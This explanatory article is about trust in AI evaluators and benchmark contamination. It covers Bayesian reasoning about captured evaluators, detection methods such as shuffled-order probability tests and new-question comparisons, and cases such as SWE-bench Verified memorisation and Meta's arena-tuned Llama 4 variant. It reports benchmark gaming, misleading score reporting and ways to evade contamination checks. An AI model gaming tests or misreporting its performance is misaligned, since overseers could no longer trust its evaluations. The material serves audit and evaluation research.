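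The verdict can also increase the suspicion, as the election result did for Ann. Take a campaigner who thinks a model is 90% likely to be dangerous and the evaluator 20% likely to be captured. The campaigner would expect an honest evaluator to have only an 18% chance of clearing the model, so a "safe" verdict should raise the suspicion of capture from 20% to 58%. An enthusiast who was equally suspicious but thought the model 90% likely to be safe should end up at only 23%. The verdict raises the campaigner's confidence that the model is safe from 10% to 27%, whereas a fully trusted evaluator would have raised it to 50%.

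Captured evaluators usually don't call every model safe. One who only softens some findings does less damage than the table implies. But if companies with dangerous models are the most eager to hire captured evaluators, a "safe" verdict deserves even less weight.

### Complaints that the loser would make anyway

An accusation is informative to the extent that people are more likely to make it when it is true. Suppose a company whose launch has been blocked would call the test unfair 95% of the time if it was unfair and 90% if it was fair. A reader who saw a 20% chance that the test was unfair should raise that to only about 21% after hearing the complaint. Accepting the result would be much more informative. The company would do so 10% of the time after a fair test and 5% of the time after an unfair one, so the reader's estimate should fall from 20% to about 11%.

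A complaint deserves more attention if it includes something others can check, such as a test question with a wrong answer key, or if it hurts the person making it. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards of Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. The Trump administration then forced Anthropic to disable its newest models. Axios' *Anthropic's Fable 5 scramble* (2026) asked why Amazon would do this to a company in which it is a major investor. A warning that costs the accuser money is more credible than the same warning from a pure rival, but Amazon also builds AI models, so it could benefit from a competitor's setback.

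Accusations move people more than this reasoning allows. In the 2018 election experiment by Berlinski and colleagues, four tweets from politicians whose party had just lost the House lowered readers' confidence in elections. Some readers may not have considered that the politicians might have tweeted the same thing after an honest count. Others may not have thought about fraud until somebody mentioned it. People have a further reason to listen to an AI developer, because it knows its own model well and may have noticed a real mistake. Nobody has tested whether these explanations hold for accusations against AI evaluators.

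Readers often can't find the information they need to check an accusation against an evaluator. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they explained the circumstances of the work, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The average score for explaining how the evaluators were chosen and paid was 0.15. Seventeen reports scored zero, including every one by METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI institute. The scores measure disclosure, not honesty, and some outside evaluators have since published more about their terms. But an honest evaluator gains little from its honesty if its report leaves out the facts that would show it.

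### How the harm could spread

Regulators who suspect an evaluator of bias might discount its sound findings. Suppose a regulator starts out 50% confident that a model is safe and must be at least 85% confident to clear it. A "safe" verdict from a trusted evaluator would be enough, but one from an evaluator with an r of 0.2 would not, so the regulator would hold back a model that deserved clearance. If the regulator instead suspects the evaluator of alarmism, it may clear a dangerous model. This is conjecture. Casper and three co-authors found that governments seldom act on adverse findings, but their study can't show whether suspicion is the reason.

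The Fable 5 affair probably isn't an example of suspicion weakening an honest evaluation. When Anthropic released the model, it cited more than 1,000 hours of testing by the UK institute, according to Lawfare. The testers had not found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request. The White House still acted against the model, after officials received a new and specific report. Somebody can find a narrow way past one safeguard even if no universal jailbreak exists, so officials could have trusted the institute completely and made the same decision.

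Companies might also choose friendlier evaluators, and their opportunity to do so is well documented. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how the leading developers largely decide who does the testing and who pays for it. Brundage and colleagues list shopping for favourable auditors among the dangers that standard contract terms should prevent, and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends early access for auditors whom the developer did not select. These passages warn that companies could choose evaluators this way, but they don't record a company doing so.

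Suspicion may encourage companies to shop for lenient evaluators in two ways, though both are conjecture. If the public distrusts every "safe" verdict equally, a company gains nothing by hiring the strictest evaluator and risks a worse result. A company can also use an accusation of bias as a respectable excuse to replace an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

Evaluators may become too cautious. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on the industry's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that could cost them future access. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises. Evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power, funding or access to models were at most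 partly independent. The paper documents this dependence but does not measure whether anyone softened a finding because of it.

A further conjecture is that false accusations can make an honest evaluator less accurate, as dependence can. An evaluator tired of being called alarmist might drop a borderline warning, while one accused of serving the industry might exaggerate a minor flaw to prove its independence.

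False accusations may also discredit true ones. If every company that fails a test calls it rigged, officials will learn to ignore the complaint, and a company with real evidence will struggle to get a hearing. This too is conjecture, but a complaint is weaker evidence of rigging when companies often complain about fair tests.

Doubt can also spread from real misconduct to tests that nobody has gamed. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, treat one controversy over benchmark results at Meta and another at OpenAI as warning signs about benchmarks in general. They concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, argue that once contamination is plausible, people have reason to doubt any claim that a model can handle new problems. Keeping the questions secret reduces contamination,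 but then everyone must trust whoever keeps them. Both papers show that some researchers have become more suspicious, but they don't measure how many or whether the suspicion has changed any decisions.

### What surveys reveal about trust in evaluators

The most direct evidence is a poll of 1,690 American adults in June 2026, shortly after the government moved against Fable 5. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 30% trusted the government more than Anthropic to determine whether the model was safe, and 14% trusted Anthropic more. The other 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. The question didn't offer an independent evaluator as an option, although 89% of respondents wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release.

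Party loyalty may have influenced some answers. Republicans, whose party held the White House, preferred the government to Anthropic by 38% to 9%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). But Democrats also trusted the government more than Anthropic, despite the administration's outspoken part in the dispute. The partisan divide was much weaker than the one over election results.

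Other surveys ask who *should* do the testing. In a Gallup poll described by Vigers and Lall in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 72% of Americans said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, 48% said the government should and 37% said each company should. Respondents could choose more than one. They were judging independent experts in general, however, and might feel differently about a particular organisation with a particular source of income.

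Polls about governing AI in general are less consistent. Fathom (2025) found that 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, 50% trusted technology companies and 35% trusted the federal government. Independent experts and nonprofits also came first in Fathom's later survey, *AI Governance*. Fathom promotes independent verification of AI, so these results support its position, but they agree with Gallup's. The low figure for the government is harder to reconcile with Verasight's poll, in which twice as many people sided with the government as with the company. Perhaps people who distrust the government in general still prefer its judgement to that of a company assessing its own product.

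The largest academic survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals with randomly varied features. People were only about three percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put a government in charge than one that let technology firms regulate themselves, and in Brazil they slightly preferred self-regulation. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey from spring 2025 that asked 2,000 Americans whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. The most common single answer was "None of the above". Neither survey asked about evaluators.

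Researchers have also run experiments on audits and certification labels, which suggest that an outside check makes people trust an AI product or its maker more. But nobody seems to have published the experiment that matters most here, which would give people a safety evaluation to read, show some of them an accusation against the evaluator, and ask all of them how far they believe the result. Without it, the value of r is unknown, and the many people who have never heard of any evaluator may have no settled value to measure.

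### Where the comparison with elections breaks down

The calculation applies to any procedure that people suspect, but the research on voters applies less widely. An election has millions of losers, most of whom know little about how officials count ballots. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. They have engineers who can rerun a test and lawyers who can challenge a regulator in court, so their complaints may be better informed than a voter's. Those complaints may also be less sincere, because a company can privately believe a finding and attack it in public to protect a launch. Surveys of voters' beliefs are a poor guide to that tactic, but they are probably a better guide to the reactions of legislators, journalists and the public, most of whom can't check a result themselves and rely on people they already trust.

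Elections also have a true count that both sides accept in principle as the right answer, and officials can recount paper ballots to check it. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic mainly contested how much the finding mattered. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) reports that the company called the flaw a "narrow potential jailbreak" that did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* reports that Anthropic also said the technique had exposed only minor security flaws that other public models could find too. The government considered the same finding serious enough to restrict the model. Repeating the test would not have settled this, because the two sides disagreed about how much danger is acceptable. A company in this position can reject the conclusion without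 accusing anyone of cheating, which a losing candidate can rarely do.

Evaluation results also come in degrees. Evaluators may find that a model is harmless in biology, worrying in hacking and too poorly understood to judge in another area, so the same company can win and lose in one report. An evaluation result doesn't last as long as an election result either. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluators examined. By the time anyone resolves a dispute about a test, the company may have replaced the model.

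Mixed results help an honest evaluator. In the calculation, a single adverse finding rules out an evaluator who would clear everything, so a report that criticises a model in some respects is more believable when it calls the model safe in others. A captured evaluator could exploit this by adding a few harmless criticisms, so criticism makes a report more believable only if it harms the company in some way.

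## Checking a claim that a model was trained on the test

Someone with enough access could usually determine whether a model's training data contained a test. The best evidence is the training data itself. Investigators who can't see the data may be able to examine the probabilities the model assigns to pieces of text. Most outsiders have only the model's answers.

Dates can disprove some accusations. If a developer stopped collecting training data in March, the data can't contain questions written in May. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, recommends that every contamination audit record the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff, the date when data collection stopped. An early cutoff doesn't rule out contamination, though, because developers may add newer data in later stages of training, and many benchmarks take their questions from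 older exams or websites.

### Searching the training data

Software can search training data for long runs of text that also appear in a test. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words when it built GPT-3 and of 50 characters for GPT-4. A match can occur without a leak, because a reading test that quotes Wikipedia will match any training data that includes Wikipedia, even if the questions never leaked. Investigators therefore need to check whether the question and its answer also appear in the training data.

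Some publishers also put a marker string, a long random code, in every file of a benchmark. If the code turns up in the training data, the data included at least one page containing it. Its absence proves little, because people who copy questions to a forum rarely copy the code. Investigators who can't see the data have similar evidence if the model can recite the code.

Olmo 3's developers publish its training data, and Spiesberger and colleagues searched it. One dataset contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the developers had reported a score. The developers had tried to filter out test items and have since corrected the error. A company that keeps its data secret could make the same mistake without anyone outside finding out.

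Paraphrased test items are harder to find in training data than exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve a test item, even if the wording is very different. Training on such examples is "soft contamination". One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does this by a different method.

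To find semantic duplicates, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each test item, they picked out the training texts with the closest numbers, then asked another AI model whether each text posed the same task as the item. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest. Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the items from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems.

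These figures depend on the AI judge, which wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs and missed up to 30% of the looser matches when checked against human labels. With hundreds of candidates for each test item, even a small error rate can produce many false matches, so a stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs. The true figures could still be higher, because the search covered so little of the early training data.

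Ordinary filters remove very few of these duplicates. The best filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together caught 11% of them and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. A developer can therefore truthfully report that it filtered its data and still have trained on paraphrases of most of a test.

Training on paraphrased test items can raise a model's score considerably. Spiesberger and colleagues trained three small models on 10,000 examples each, then repeated the training with 500 of the examples replaced by rewritten items from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They included four rewrites of each item in half of the benchmark, a rate they estimated from the MBPP duplicates in Olmo's data. The contaminated models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than the clean ones on the other half of MuSR, which had no rewrites. For Olmo, part of the gap came from the clean model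 getting worse during training. In a separate experiment, training on paraphrases of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped.

Soft contamination is poor evidence of cheating, because any large collection of programming text will include standard exercises such as flattening a list. Even if the developer did nothing wrong, a high score on MBPP may therefore be little indication of how a model handles unfamiliar problems.

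### Using the model's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of those that appear in a text gives the probability of the whole text. Text from the training data tends to get a higher probability than similar text the model wasn't trained on. Commercial providers increasingly withhold these probabilities, so methods that need them work mainly on models that anyone can download, or with the developer's help.

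The best-known method uses the order of the questions. Suppose a benchmark's publisher put 1,000 questions in a random order before releasing them. If a model never trained on the released file, the published order is no more likely than any other to get the highest probability from the model. The investigator calculates the probability the model assigns to the file in its published order, then shuffles the questions 99 times and calculates the probability of each shuffled version. If the published order has a higher probability than all 99, p = 1/100 = 0.01, meaning that a model that never trained on the file would produce such a result only 1% of the time. If three shuffled versions have a higher probability than the published order, p = 4/100 = 0.04.

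Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) introduced this test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, along with a more sensitive version that divides the file into blocks and compares the published order of each block with the average of its shuffled orders. They trained a model on ordinary text mixed with ten test sets, each repeated between 1 and 100 times. The test missed all three sets that appeared once and caught all seven that appeared at least ten times. In a further experiment, it began to work reliably when a set appeared about four times.

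The order test can give a false alarm if the published order has a pattern, such as numbered questions. Oren and colleagues designed it to catch accidental training on test questions. It detects only word-for-word copies in the published order, so a developer who wanted to cheat could evade it by shuffling the questions before training.

Other methods compare the test items with similar text that the model certainly did not train on. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three leading methods on 25 models. Of the 335 verdicts, 201 (60%) were correct, while tossing a coin would have got about half right.

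The most successful of the three, LLM Dataset Inference, was right 28 times out of 32 when it had a truly comparable set of unseen text. It did worse with real benchmarks, where it gave false positives for three versions of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, on questions from MMLU and DROP. These errors probably arose because the comparison questions differed from the benchmark questions in style or difficulty.

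Another method avoids the problem by generating its own comparison text. It got 12 of 32 verdicts right when it had 2,000 documents to learn from, about as many as a typical benchmark would provide, and 23 of 32 right when it had far more. The third method, CoDeC, gave similar scores to the parts of a dataset that a model had trained on and the parts it hadn't. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using CoDeC only to compare models.

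Reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good answers, can also conceal earlier contamination, according to *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), which tested ten detection methods. The strongest current models have all had a lot of this training.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

An investigator who has only the model's answers can write new questions that resemble the old ones and see whether the score falls. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular benchmark of primary-school arithmetic, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k.

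The comparison is fair only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so the researchers matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. They also ran three checks:

- People who tried to pick out one new problem from among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.
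- Two models that were older than GSM8k, and so could not have trained on it, scored about the same on both sets.

The new problems were, if anything, slightly easier, but some models did up to 8% worse on them. Scores tended to fall more for models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

A fall in score has to be larger than chance would produce. Suppose a model gets 80% of old questions right and 74% of equally hard new ones, with *n* questions in each set. Investigators divide the fall by the typical size of a chance difference:

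z = (0.80 − 0.74) ÷ √(0.77 × 0.23 × 2/n)

The 0.77 is the average of the two scores, and 0.23 is the rest.

| Questions in each set | z | Chance that a clean model's score would fall this much |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 300 | 1.7 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.07% |

The fall is strong evidence that something is wrong if each set has 1,000 questions, but with only 100 in each, about one clean model in six would do as badly by chance. Investigators would need roughly 600 questions in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a real six-point difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

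Many tests of dangerous abilities have far fewer questions, because specialists have to write each one, so this comparison will rarely settle a dispute about them. It can still expose crude cheating. If a model refuses 95% of the harmful requests on a published list but only 80% of similar new ones, z is about 3.2 with 100 requests in each set.

A large fall in score doesn't prove that the developer trained on the test, since the new questions may be harder in some way nobody noticed. A steady score doesn't rule it out either. Zhang and colleagues suspected that some leading models had trained on GSM8k but were good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems anyway. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score held up, and the company is unlikely to have removed the test questions from the training data for that model alone.

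Training on a test can also improve a model's performance on new questions in the same style. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MuSR, its score rose from 66% to 88% on that half and 87% on the other. An investigator who compared old MuSR questions with new ones would have found nothing wrong. The model's score on a different set of detective puzzles did not rise, which suggests that it had learned little beyond the style of the test, but this is weak evidence because its score on those puzzles was close to guessing throughout. The researchers recommend testing models on a second benchmark from the same field where they score clearly better than chance.

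Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small models from scratch on ordinary text plus between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems that requires written solutions. With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply, but they fell almost to zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. These models had only memorised the solutions, so a comparison with new questions would have revealed the contamination.

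The two studies used different tests and training methods, and the largest model in the MATH experiments had only 344 million parameters, compared with 7 billion or more in the MuSR experiments. A larger model may be better at learning something general from test questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a single copy of MATH made the models much better at predicting the text of its solutions. The researchers estimated that no amount of training on the clean data would have achieved this. Yet a single copy hardly changed the models' scores, so proving that a test was in the training data doesn't prove that the score is wrong. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, however, so a few copies might matter more for a commercial model.

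*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a check that needs only the model's answers and no new questions. The investigator asks the model to continue a test item from several points, first with the item alone and then with similar items from the same benchmark placed before it. The extra items usually improve the model's predictions of unfamiliar text but tend to worsen its predictions of text it has memorised.

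On 11 open models, this method ranked a dataset from the training data above one from outside it about 95% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and earlier methods that needed only answers scored 56% to 73%. At a 5% false alarm rate, it identified 89% of the datasets the models had trained on. But the datasets from outside the training data were all newer than the models, so the method may have been partly detecting the age of the text.

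The method did not work on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied to the text instead of continuing it. For two DeepSeek models and one from Kimi, the results did not clearly differ from those on control material written in 2026. As models improve, they predict more text correctly without help, which leaves less for the method to measure. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers alone cannot prove what its developer used for training.

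### False alarms and missed cases

Anyone who checks enough models will find one that looks suspicious, even if none of them trained on the test. At the 5% threshold, checking 50 clean models produces an average of 2.5 false alarms and has a 92% chance of producing at least one. An accuser who publishes only the checks that models failed can make an honest company look guilty, much as people made the 2020 election look crooked by searching the results for anomalies.

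A simple remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of checks, which for 50 models lowers it from 5% to 0.1%. The basic order test with 99 shuffles could then never flag a model, because its p-value can't be lower than 1%. It would need at least 999 shuffles. The drop from 80% to 74% on 1,000 questions, which has a 0.07% probability for a clean model, would only just meet the new threshold.

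The chance that a flagged model trained on the test also depends on how common contamination is. Suppose 10 models out of 100 trained on a test and a method catches 8 of them. At the 5% threshold, it will also flag 4 or 5 of the 90 clean models, so a third or more of the flagged models will be clean.

If a method finds nothing, it may have been too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the smallest share of contaminated items that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% threshold:

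smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 ÷ (e × √m)

Here *m* is the number of items the audit checks. The method gives each item a score, and *e* is the average difference, in standard deviations, between the scores of items that were in the training data and items that weren't. If *e* is 0.5, an audit of 1,000 items will probably miss contamination that affects less than about 16% of them. An audit of 100 items could easily miss contamination even if nearly half of the items had leaked.

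The formula is only a guide. Shihab and colleagues used it to decide how many items to check in nine cases that had passed their validity checks, and none of the audits performed as predicted. Simulating the planned audit beforehand worked better for them. Both approaches require examples that the investigator knows were in the training data and comparable ones that weren't. For a closed model, usually only the developer can supply these.

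### Answers found through web search

Many AI systems can now search the web, so a model may find the answers during the test even if they were never in its training data. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search agents made by Perplexity. For about 3% of questions, the agents found a copy of the benchmark with answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. One agent discarded its own calculation and gave the answer it had found.

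When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Because the leak affected so few questions, this would change the overall score by less than half a percentage point. That could still decide which company comes first in a close ranking. Other sites may carry the same questions, so blocking one may not remove every leak.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found leaks in all six medical benchmarks it examined. The agent Tongyi Deep Research came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one benchmark, MedMCQA. Across the benchmarks, leaks raised scores by up to 4%. Pages that merely named the benchmark often appeared in the search results but did not consistently help. Accuracy rose sharply only when the agent opened a page that contained the answer.

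Leaks can be common without affecting the score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Another agent, Valyu, had no leaks on the same questions, probably because it searched selected sources such as the medical database PubMed. On a benchmark made from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%.

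Evaluators can reduce leaks by restricting what the model can search. *Glasseek* (2026), which describes a method for training and testing search agents, filters the agent's queries and the results, removing benchmark names and sites known to carry answers. These filters block only leaks that somebody has already identified.

Search leaks are easier to prove than contaminated training data if the evaluator logs every query and every page the model opens. The evaluator can search the log for the answers, block the pages that contain them and rerun the affected questions. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. An improved check flagged 11 questions that the model had solved in unintended ways. With the leaks removed, the model still answered 8 of them correctly, and Anthropic lowered the published score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

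Outsiders can rarely repeat such a check on a commercial research agent. Wang and colleagues note that these products generally provide a summary and a list of links, but not the queries or intermediate steps. Publishing the full search log would let a rival or critic look for leaks independently.

### What it would take to clear a closed model

A developer accused of training on a test may point out that independent researchers looked for contamination and found none. This is weak evidence if the researchers had only the model's answers. They could have missed a single copy of the test, a shuffled copy or a set of paraphrases in the training data, and later training might have hidden the signs. The finding also applies only to the version they examined, because the developer may train the next one on different data.

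To clear itself, a developer would have to give an auditor:

- searchable training data from every stage, including text that other AI models wrote
- records that connect this data to the released model and show that nothing is missing
- the filters it used, and what they removed
- the model's probabilities for the test items
- comparable items that were in the training data and others that weren't, so that the auditor can measure how often each method is wrong

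With all this, an auditor could establish that the data contained no exact copies of the test and could estimate the number of paraphrases. It would be hardest to prove that the data is complete, because a dishonest developer could leave out the incriminating files. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests can't yet replace open records of where training data came from.

The auditor could search the developer's data on the company's premises, so the developer wouldn't have to publish it, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.

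Spiesberger and colleagues warn that it would be unfair to treat Olmo 3 as unusually contaminated, since they could find the problem only because its developers disclosed more than most do. If critics punish developers for allowing a search, other developers will learn not to allow one.

| Claim | Access needed | What counts as proof | What remains unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data contained exact copies of the test | Training data | Matching questions and answers in files used to train this version of the model | Whether the copies changed the score, unless somebody trains a clean version for comparison |
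| The training data contained paraphrases of the test | Training data | Pairs that independent reviewers agree pose the same task | How much the paraphrases raised the score, and which similarities are unfair |
| The developer trained the model on the published test file | The model's probabilities | The published order is more probable than nearly all random orders, after allowing for the number of checks | Single, shuffled or reworded copies |
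| The score exaggerates the model's ability | Answers only | A clear fall on enough new questions of equal difficulty shows that the old score is too high for questions of that kind | Why the score fell, and any unfair gain that carries over to the new questions |
| The model looked up the answers during the test | Full search logs | The model opened a page with the answer and fails the question when the page is blocked | Leaks on pages missing from the log |
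| The developer contaminated the data on purpose | Internal messages, training records or witnesses | Evidence that someone knew the material came from the test and chose to use it | Intent, if outsiders have only scores and answers |
| The model never trained on the test | All training data, with proof that it is complete | No copies or paraphrases in any stage of training | Paraphrases that the search missed, and any files the developer withheld |

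## What past accusations of benchmark gaming turned out to show

Between December 2024 and July 2026, six prominent cases raised doubts about AI models' benchmark scores. All six concerned ordinary abilities such as coding and mathematics, where a developer benefits from a high score, so none is an exact precedent for a dispute about a safety evaluation. Several involved more than one claim, and a company might admit one and deny another. Outsiders often could not check the denial.

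### Proved: leaked questions in Soofi S and SWE-bench Verified

The clearest proof came from Soofi S, an unusually open language model for German and English. A consortium of German research institutes and companies released it in July 2026 and published much of its training data. Shortly afterwards, people looking through one of the datasets found reworded questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Some were in English and some in machine-translated German.

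The developers confirmed the finding. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, explain that the dataset should have contained only reworded training questions from 25 standard benchmarks. Many benchmarks have separate questions for training and testing models. GPQA has only test questions, but Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, labels them "train" by default. The consortium's software selected questions by label, so it included GPQA's test questions. The same error let in the TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling benchmarks.

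Outsiders can check much of this explanation. Anyone can look up GPQA's label. The consortium had not reported scores on the other three benchmarks, so it had little to gain from training on them. The published data proves contamination but does not suggest that anyone meant to cheat.

The leak was not apparent from the model's scores. During the later part of training, its score on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest subset of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, while its score on the coding benchmark HumanEval rose more, by 18.3 points. Measuring how much of the GPQA rise came from the leaked questions would require retraining the model without them.

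The German consortium that released Soofi S withdrew its GPQA scores and recalculated the averages for every model in its comparison. The ranking did not change, but the consortium lost one of its launch claims. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) had reported that Soofi S led an Nvidia model with the same design by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond. The consortium also corrected the dataset, although the model had already trained on the questions.

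To prevent another leak, the consortium now checks each benchmark's original publication to see which questions are meant for training. It also searches its training data for runs of words from its tests. This search alone would probably have missed the GPQA questions, because they had new wording and some were in another language.

Nicolas Flores-Herr of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, a member of the consortium, presented the incident as evidence that openness works, since the community could find the problem only because the data was public. The Decoder also reports that Ellamind confirmed the model's results with questions it had kept private. But Ellamind belongs to the consortium and some of the model's core developers work there, so this was not a third-party evaluation.

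The second proved leak involved SWE-bench Verified and affected models from several companies. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem and writes a fix, which hidden tests check. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 after three experts reviewed each problem, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same.

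OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests were faulty, and models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI audited 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded one particular way of writing the fix. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentioned.
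- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task had not requested. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

This amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The share among the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit is unknown, but probably lower because o3 could usually solve them. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement.

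Some models did solve problems that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that Django, the software it was fixing, had added the parameter in version 4.1 or 4.2. Information about that change was evidently in its training data.

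OpenAI then had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official fixes and tried different ways of getting the models to recall them. All three reproduced the fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini recalled details of one task when given only its identification number.

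Such exact recall is hard to explain unless the models were trained on the material. For the strongest examples, a separate AI judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI had a commercial interest in embarrassing its rivals, but it implicated its own model too. Its announcement gives selected examples but no count of leaked tasks for each model, so readers can't tell which company's score was the most inflated, or by how much.

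OpenAI also found no evidence of gaming. The problems and fixes had been public for years, and a developer could have included them by training on ordinary open-source code, without looking for the benchmark. Branford and Kraft mention another suspicion, that developers choose training examples closely resembling SWE-bench tasks. Asking a model to recall the official fixes can't test that.

The benchmark lost credibility, but no single company was blamed, because every model OpenAI tested had been trained on some of the material. OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder leaks and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

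### Admitted: Grok 4.5 and Meta's arena entry

SpaceXAI trained the model Grok 4.5 with Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool. In a footnote to its July 2026 launch post, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's benchmark of tasks from real coding sessions. Cursor described the exact impact as "unclear", left the score out of the post and removed the code from the data for future models.

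The score did appear on the benchmark's public leaderboard, where Cursor marked it with an asterisk and explained the leak. Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 both scored 66.7% at their high settings, but Grok 4.5 cost less than half as much per task, so a customer who missed the asterisk might have thought it was better value.

Cursor helped train the model and runs the test, and it is the only source for its account of the leak. It had an obvious reason to call the leak an accident. But it also volunteered a fact that made its new product look less impressive, which makes the rest of its account more believable.

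Cursor has since released CursorBench 4.0, which has harder tasks, but its leaderboard lists only later Grok models, so Grok 4.5's scores on the two versions can't be compared. Two entries that had scored about as well as Grok 4.5 on the old version, Opus 5 at its high setting and GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, fell by 22 and 25.5 points on the new one. A much larger fall for Grok 4.5 would have suggested that the leak had helped it a lot.

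Meta admitted the problem after other people had noticed it. In April 2025 the company released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement reported a rating of 1417 on the chatbot arena for "an experimental chat version," which took second place. Visitors to the arena's website put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players.

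Users soon found that the model they downloaded behaved very differently from the one on the arena. Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a newsletter article, called the results "fake" and criticised Meta for not releasing the model behind them. The arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons people had voted on. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers in these comparisons were longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The public version ranked 32nd when the arena tested it.

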